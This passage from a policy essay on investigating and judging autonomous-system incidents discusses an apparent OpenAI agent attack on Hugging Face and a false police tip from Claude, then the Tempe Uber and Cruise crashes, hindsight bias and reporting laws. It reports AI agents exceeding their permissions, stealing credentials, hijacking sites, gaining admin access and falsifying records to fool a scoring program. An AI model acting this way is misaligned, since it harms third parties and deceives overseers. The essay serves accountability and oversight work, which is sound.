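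An accident board would probably start with the decision of 27 June. It would ask what the staff on call had seen, whether they knew about the sighting in May, and whether they had the authority to stop a test. The public has only OpenAI's version of that decision. The company hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate its findings, but it retained them to assist its lawyers.

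### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics thought OpenAI had kept too much control. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Other critics objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could remove passages and decline to invite the same people next time, yet still got credit for letting outsiders in.

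A commentary in Tech Policy Press also criticised the dates, arguing that the public needs to know what happened after Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI noticed the activity in its own systems. The agreed period ended on 13 July. OpenAI says that in the following six days its agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The choice makes sense for a study of that attack, but it excluded later events that may have been more alarming.

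The investigators disclosed these limits, listing what was out of scope and stating at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted to a conflict, because they knew that a bad experience could discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

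OpenAI describes the review as independent in its own report. In support, it can cite more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, two further invitations and the publication of a highly embarrassing document. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to make so much public.

The computing credits are a weak reason for suspicion. The investigators spent them on reading OpenAI's evidence, and METR's *Updates* (2026) record that the organisation had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's need for access is a better reason, because an organisation that studies unreleased models can do little if their owners stop cooperating. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that they give it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

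The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions about the questions OpenAI agreed to let them ask. Their findings about the agents deserve a good deal of trust. The report is no assurance about the subjects it left out, though the phrase "independent investigation" can easily give the impression that it is.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 9 September, Anthropic announced broader terms for an investigation of its own four incidents. METR would have eight weeks instead of six days, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Two of the main objections to the OpenAI investigation therefore don't apply to this one, although Anthropic could still refuse an extension.

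The eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November, but in late November METR's list of publications still contained no report on the incidents. The two sides may have extended the work, and a careful investigation of this size could easily take longer. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this was a separate project on the speed of the company's research.

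In that project, Anthropic redacted a lot before publication, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that competitors could use them to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is plausible, but the company that benefits from a redaction shouldn't be the only judge of it. A regulator could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusions.

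### Legal duties to report

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents, because investigators can't request records of incidents they don't know about. These laws differ in what the recipient of a report can do next.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Power to demand records or send investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None for the emergency office that receives the report; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
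| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new state office will oversee developers, but the act creates no accident investigators |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days after the company becomes aware, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities can demand documents and data, and inspect premises |
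| The US order on automated vehicles, issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 | Crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | The road safety regulator can demand records, inspect vehicles and order recalls |

Article 73 also protects evidence. The company must carry out its own investigation of the incident, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes before it tells the authorities. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the article will have little effect until December 2027.

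The power to demand records matters because a first report can be incomplete. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's initial reports to the road safety regulator left out the dragging. The regulator could insist on a fuller account, whereas an office that can only receive reports would have depended on Cruise to correct the omission. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million.

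Thresholds are the other weakness. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would have to fit the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but mainly to fool a scoring program. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualifies, even though any sensible investigator would want to hear about it.

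State attorneys general can demand records under older laws. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 of them wrote to OpenAI in early August, directing it to keep everything related to the intrusion. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena addressed to all of OpenAI's main companies, their employees and their board members, a group much wider than the nine researchers who spoke to METR and Redwood. But these officials enforce consumer protection and other laws, so they will mainly look for violations, and a company under that kind of investigation has good reason to respond only through its lawyers.

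### Plans for standing investigators

Britain has chosen the accident-board model for driverless vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can enter premises and require people to supply information and evidence. Their job is to understand and reduce risks, not to decide who is to blame. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The act covers vehicles on roads, so these inspectors could not investigate an AI agent that attacked a website.

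As of early December 2026, the United States has several bills but no such body for AI. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to proposing an accident board. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would create a five-member board with subpoena power and no regulatory role. The board would have to publish its findings, and people could report near misses to it anonymously. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, describes a bipartisan proposal from November.

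Other bills would make companies report but would not create a board. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, the bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might well not have covered that attack, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems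 offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised many investigations of technology companies. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, so they may take up the unanswered questions about July before any new board does. But the committees are partisan and have little technical staff, and hearings are poorly suited to reviewing 1,300 transcripts.

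### Telling the people affected

All four reporting duties in the table require reports to public authorities, but none requires a company to inform any person or organisation harmed by its system.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, contacted the FBI and told the public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, they found that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. An earlier warning might have saved Hugging Face several days of hunting for an unknown attacker. Some victims wait longer to learn who was responsible. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until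 Reuters made them public.

The false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police did no known damage, but a detective who believed it could have spent the 72 days before Anthropic found it following a false lead, or questioned an innocent person about a killing. Anthropic could not have known whether this had happened, because only the police could check how they had used the tip. The police need to be told early enough to check while they can still undo the consequences.

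The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers a partial model. It requires an organisation to tell people without undue delay about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk. A similar duty for autonomous systems could require a short notice within a few days, stating what the system did, when, and whom to contact. An explanation of the cause could follow once investigators have one.

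Such a duty would have helped less in Philadelphia than it might seem, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents, and may even reward it for not looking. Companies must therefore also have a duty to search their records regularly, and an investigator should be able to ask when the company could first have found the incident as well as when it did.

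## Judging the conduct and deciding who answers for it

Once investigators have worked out what happened, a forum still has to judge it. That means answering three questions:

- Did the conduct break a norm that applied at the time?
- Could the actor reasonably have avoided breaking it?
- Which person or organisation has to answer for it?

Whether a flight broke a norm, whether the breach was avoidable and who should answer for it are separate questions. If the aviation authority closed a helipad to drones one minute before a delivery drone arrived, the flight broke a norm that the company had no chance to follow. If the authority closed it a week earlier but the company's map supplier failed to pass on the closure, the flight was avoidable, and the supplier may have more to explain than the company. A forum that doesn't separate these questions may blame whoever was closest to the harm.

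### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

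| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | A vehicle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve onto a straight road |
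| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second; the operator looks up shortly afterwards |
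| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounds, and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never put together the path of a person walking across the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. At 1.2 seconds, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the software's maximum braking of 7 m/s²,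 it needed more room than that to stop:

stopping distance = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

Braking at that rate straight away would still have made the collision much less severe:

impact speed = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 29 km/h

The car hit her at 63 km/h. The lower figure is a best case, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had limited how quickly the software could apply them. After the crash, the company quadrupled that limit, removed the delay, and let the software brake hard to soften a collision.

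The operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, she had put her personal phone by the console, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

Uber had removed the second operator from each car about five months earlier. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The division running the tests had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety.

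The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system closely when it seldom fails. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

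### Four standards of judgement

A forum can reach different verdicts on the same conduct by comparing it with different things.

| Standard | Result in Tempe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human | An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react | People and machines are good at different things |
| The best available system | Volvo's own emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations | A rival's system may be secret, or newer than the one under review |
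| The developer's own promises | Uber banned phones and required drug tests, but enforced neither rule consistently | A company that promises little is hard to fault |
| Written criteria | State law forbade drivers to watch video and pedestrians to cross there, but no law set a safety standard for the software | Legislators may not have foreseen the conduct |

Britain has chosen the careful human as its standard for driverless cars. This standard is easy to understand and sets a sensible minimum, but it can be too lenient towards a machine that sees in every direction and never tires. To judge the operator in Tempe, a forum also has to decide which careful human to compare her with. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, complained that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car.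 They wanted her compared with somebody monitoring an automated one.

They had a point, because the board's own report cites decades of research showing that people supervise reliable automation very badly. A commentary on the website Visual Expert goes further, arguing that the board contradicted its own analysis by naming the operator as the cause. But the fairer comparison doesn't necessarily excuse her. Even a conscientious monitor's mind may wander after 70 uneventful trips, but starting a television show is a choice made while still alert. If the board is right about the phone, she fell short of both standards.

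In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was an unusually fair choice of best available system to compare with Uber's software because it was already in the car. Uber had disabled it whenever its own software was driving, since the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo ran the simulations of its system itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which probably made the results too favourable. However, Thatcham Research, an independent British laboratory, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

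A developer's promises are most useful as evidence of what it knew. Uber's ban on phones shows that it recognised the danger of distraction, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by a distracted operator.

The written criteria covered the two individuals much more fully than the company. A prosecutor could look up the rules that Vasquez and Herzberg had allegedly broken, but Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person on board. A forum should normally start with the written criteria, since the actor could have known them. Where those criteria don't cover the conduct, the forum can use the other standards to judge whether the actor took reasonable care, as long as it explains its choice.

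### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Reviewers nearly always know the outcome of the events they are judging. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) tested how this knowledge affects people. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had supposedly occurred.

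Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, the reported outcome always seemed more likely to the people who had read about it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read of a British victory also gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

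The effect can reverse a verdict on whether an actor took reasonable care. Some American courts call it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a company declined to spend 60,000 on preventing an accident that had a 5% chance of happening and would do 1 million of damage:

expected harm in foresight = 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

On this test, the company acted reasonably. In Fischhoff's data, reading that something had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds. A reviewer with the same bias would raise the 5% to about 9.5%:

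expected harm in hindsight = 0.095 × 1,000,000 = 95,000

The same decision now looks negligent.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found such a reversal in an experiment modelled on a lawsuit. Participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. They were told to require the precaution if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. The precaution seemed necessary to 24% of those who saw only what the city knew beforehand, while 57% of those who judged the city after a flood found it negligent for not taking the precaution.

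Outcome bias, a related problem, is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, a reasonable bet worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. A later replication of the medical study with 692 people found a larger effect than the original, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

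The evidence on hindsight bias is less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. A forum should take the bias seriously but not assume that it adds 10.8 points to every estimate.

### What reviewers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to tell people to disregard the outcome, but it hardly works. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average gap shrank only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the drawbridge experiment, people given a specific warning about hindsight found the city negligent 56% of the time, compared with 57% for those who were not warned.

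Making people work out how things could have gone differently helps more. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that hindsight bias shrank when people explained how the opposite result might have come about. One or two plausible alternatives seem to be enough. In a later experiment by Sanna and colleagues, people who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found it so difficult.

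The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises supervisors to consider what was known at the time before they comment on a decision. A forum can enforce this by giving reviewers a file that stops just before the harm. The reviewers write down how dangerous the situation looks and what they would do, and only then learn what happened. The file should be mixed with others in which nothing went wrong, or reviewers will guess that it ended badly. Like the foresight groups in the experiments, these reviewers judge without knowing the outcome, so the bias doesn't arise. This won't work for a famous case, because every qualified reviewer already knows what happened.

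Reviewers of a famous case can still rely on evidence that dates from before the harm. Police called the Tempe crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019), and one board member called it predictable. Both had the benefit of hindsight, but Uber's own records support them:

- Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they met real ones routinely.
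- Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.
- A poster in the company's garage showed a driver staring at a phone, as True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes.

A fair reviewer should also look for earlier evidence that favours the company. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of 37 recorded crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car. That record is some evidence of how the cars handled everyday driving, but it is of little use in judging what would happen if the software and the operator failed together.

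Reviewers also have to work out what the actor could perceive. In the video from the car, Herzberg emerges from darkness two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), concluded that the video was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis. Board investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road much brighter than it looked on film. Police drove the same car along it and spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. Their test had a hindsight problem too, because the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew someone would be there.

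To check for outcome bias, a forum can ask how it would treat the same conduct if nobody had been harmed. On her previous lap, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber's records suggest that if a supervisor had noticed, she would have been retrained or dismissed, since the company retrained nine of the 18 operators it caught and dismissed the other nine. The law can still consider outcomes, since homicide requires a death and victims need compensation. But the outcome should affect the consequences more than the assessment of how carefully somebody behaved.

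### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, having worked with Uber before. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and sent the case back. Her letter gave no reasons, so the public cannot tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law did not cover the company's conduct.

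Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal's post about the case. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

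| | Accident board | Criminal process |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause | Guilty plea and probation |
| Uber | Its poor safety culture contributed; it should finish building a safety management system | No charge |
| Arizona | Its weak oversight contributed; it should vet companies before they test | No case |

The board and the prosecutors did not contradict each other, because only the prosecutors needed a defendant who had committed a crime. Although the board named the operator as the probable cause, none of its six recommendations was about punishing or retraining her. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber.

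By the defence's account, Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Arizona's governor also suspended the company's tests. But only the person with the least power over the test programme received a criminal sentence, and no court made Uber explain in public why it had removed the second operator or neglected its cameras.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator was the nearest person when the system failed, but had only limited control over what it did. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the aircraft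 by hand.

Blame falls on the nearest person partly because that person's mistake is the easiest to see. Anyone can understand a video of somebody looking at her lap. It takes much longer to explain why software that kept reclassifying a pedestrian also lost track of the pedestrian's path, and hundreds of people may have contributed to that design.

The Tempe car shows how a design can create a moral crumple zone. Its alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. If the operator's only task had been to respond to alerts, Uber would have given her a duty nobody could perform. Office workers who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day could end up in the same position. If one of those actions empties a customer's account, the log will show who approved it.

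Vasquez was supposed to watch the road continuously, and she could brake or steer at any time. This duty was more demanding than responding to alerts, but also more achievable, at least for a few seconds at a time. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. The case for holding her to it is fairly strong. She had completed three weeks of training and knew that phones were forbidden. Everyone else on the road depended on her because the software was unfinished. If a company's failings excused its operators, the last person able to prevent a death would have less reason to pay attention.

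Elish's argument and the prosecutor's are compatible, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. Vasquez can be fully answerable for neglecting the road while Uber is fully answerable for a test programme that relied on one badly supervised person. The injustice in Tempe is mainly that no one required Uber to answer for that programme in a criminal court or at a public trial.

Before blaming an operator, a forum should find out whether a conscientious person could have done the job for a whole shift with the time, information and authority this operator had. If not, the organisation that designed the job should answer first.

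### Whether being held to account makes people more careful

The argument for holding operators to their duties assumes that people take more care when they expect to answer for their conduct. Experiments support this only under certain conditions. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they make up their minds, do not know which answer the audience favours, and regard the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask.

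Accountability can make thinking worse when people know what their audience wants or have already committed themselves. In the first case they tend to give the audience what it wants, and in the second they tend to defend their decision. The review also distinguishes accountability for outcomes from accountability for process. People who expect to answer for how they decide generally weigh the alternatives more evenly, whereas those who expect to answer only for results are more likely to persist with a failing course of action in the hope of vindicating it.

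An engineer who will be blamed only if a test ends badly has some reason to keep quiet about early warnings and hope the test goes well. If reviewers regularly ask how she handled warnings, even when no harm followed, she has more reason to report them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested how accountability affects people supervising a machine. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed bad advice less often. Making students answer for their response times or for how well they kept on course did not bring the same improvement.

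This suggests that Uber could have made its operators more attentive by regularly reviewing the camera recordings and discussing them with the operators. Instead, it gave Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A short experiment with students can't show how long the benefit would last over months of night shifts, and complacency probably has causes that accountability cannot remove. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a supervisor. That seems a better way to keep drivers watching the road than the distant threat of prosecution.

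### Hearing the actor before judging

A forum should let the actor respond before it reaches a verdict, partly because the actor may know something that would change it. What Vasquez was looking at is still in dispute. She told the board's investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was distracted by her employer's software, and Uber would have to provide more of the explanation.

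Her lawyers also alleged that the grand jury never saw important evidence in her favour, and that police had relied too heavily on Uber despite a warning from a whistleblower. These are one side's arguments, and some are weak. For instance, the lawyers stressed that her conduct came only ninth and tenth among the board's 19 findings, but the findings are listed in the order of the report's analysis, not by importance. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test the stronger claims.

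Hearing the actor also helps the forum. When an actor has to give a specific account, records can prove it false, as the tablet's data show. People are also more likely to accept a verdict and act on it if they had a real chance to influence it.

The accident board made Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department formal parties to its investigation, but not Vasquez, although investigators interviewed her and the board later named her conduct as the probable cause. Newspapers and prosecutors quote a safety board's findings, so anyone it plans to criticise needs a chance to reply. Public inquiries in Britain provide one by sending a warning letter before they publish significant criticism of a person.

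A forum reviewing an autonomous system could do the same by sending the operator, the developer and any individual it expected to criticise the relevant draft findings and the evidence behind them, and allowing perhaps four weeks for a response. Employees may need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer has an interest in blaming them. The forum should correct factual errors, publish any remaining disagreement and give reasons for its decision, but not let anyone veto a finding. Companies will usually have the money to reply at length, so the forum should also hear from the people harmed, who may know nothing about the software but can often tell when an account of the incident leaves something out.

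## Correcting the system and supervising it afterwards

Suppose the aviation authority has heard the delivery company's side and still finds it at fault for the helipad flight. Making the company pay the hospital would repair some of the harm, and fining it would discourage carelessness. Neither would stop the route planner from crossing the helipad again, so somebody also has to use what the investigators learned to change the software or the rules for using it.

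| Consequence | Main purpose | In the helipad case | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation or apology | Repair | The company tells the hospital what happened and why | It costs little, so it deters little |
| Compensation | Repair, with some deterrence | The company pays for a diverted helicopter | The next flight may be no safer |
| Fine | Deterrence | The company pays the authority | The company can pay and keep the fault |
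| Recall | Learning | The company replaces the planner in every drone | The replacement may not work |
| Limits on use | Protection while the company learns | Drones stay 500 metres from hospitals | The fault may appear somewhere else |
| Suspension | Protection and deterrence | No drone flies until the authority agrees | Customers lose harmless flights too |
| Change to training or rules | Learning | Engineers retrain the planner to put closed zones before battery life | Retraining may disturb other behaviour |

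A recall of an autonomous system often means a software update, and the vehicles may never leave the road.

### Punishment and candour

The threat of a fine gives people a reason to be careful, but also to hide their mistakes. In a 2013 review of research on debriefs, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that people who think an assessment could lead to punishment are more defensive and less willing to share information. People will soon report fewer errors to a forum that punishes every error it hears about.

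Aviation has a partial solution. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty for someone who reported the violation within ten days and did not break the rule on purpose. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

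It matters that NASA receives the reports, because pilots would be unlikely to confide in the agency that can take away their licences. The system has a statistical weakness, since a rise in reports about one airport may mean more danger or just more conscientious pilots. It is still a sensible model for AI developers. Under a similar system, an engineer who notices that an agent has reached the internet through a badly configured network could report it to a neutral body without risking her job.

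This protection covers people who come forward. It would make little sense to extend it to an organisation that is legally required to report and leaves the worst part out of its report.

### The Cruise crash and what regulators heard

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing against a red light in central San Francisco, then drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and moved off again with her underneath.

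A filing by Cruise (2024) contains two reports that the company commissioned, one about the car and one about the company's dealings with regulators. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it.

The car dragged the woman because its software wrongly registered a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this, so the car drove on to find somewhere to stop. It dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, and stopped only because one wheel was turning out of step with the others. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

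By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, described it as "the biggest issue". Even so, Cruise's representatives planned to play officials a 45-second video and wait for questions.

| Who was told | On 3 October | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging; the video failed, but Cruise sent a copy that day | Written reports after one day and ten days omitted the dragging; an update on 3 November included it |
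| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The video probably froze, and nobody mentioned the dragging | Cruise sent the video ten days later |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the video on 19 October, with a written answer that still left out the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video worked, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | |

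The city officials watched the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees in the room had never seen it before, and one described the moment the car started moving again as a "jolt of lightning". A Cruise employee says he offered to show the video to the Public Utilities Commission during the phone call, but the commission's analyst denied this in a sworn declaration.

Journalists received a shorter video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Meanwhile, they left the written reports for NHTSA mainly to a paralegal, whom the company's lawyers barely supervised.

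### Penalties for the account, separate from the crash

The DMV found out about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still.

| Date | Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The DMV suspends the driverless permit | Risk to the public, and information withheld from the DMV |
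| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 systems | The fault in its response to collisions |
| Reported in May 2024 | Cruise settles with the injured woman | Her injuries |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission fines Cruise $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty and two years of supervision | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | A false record given to NHTSA |

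The three fines total just over $2.1 million, and all were for how Cruise reported the crash. In the order opening its case, published by CPUC, the state commission told Cruise to answer for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the commission imposed the maximum of $7,500 for each day Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, an agreement that settled the reporting violations, states that the agency's separate investigation of the driving software would continue.

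Keeping the two matters apart was sensible. Cruise had a reasonable defence to the charge of hitting the woman, but no comparable defence for omitting the dragging from the "post-crash details" requested on a form. If one settlement had covered both, the company could have used its stronger case on the collision to negotiate a lower penalty for the omission. The DMV also needed to know about the dragging to decide whether the other cars should stay on the road the next day.

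The fines were small compared with the other consequences for Cruise. Fortune (2024) reported that the settlement with the woman was between $8 million and $12 million. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's permit to carry passengers remained suspended after the commission fined it. The risk of losing its permits probably provided most of the deterrence, since a company that expected to lose only $7,500 a day might well have kept quiet for longer.

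### The review that Cruise paid for

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report on Cruise's dealings with regulators. It examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise should have described the dragging aloud in every meeting, whether or not the video worked.

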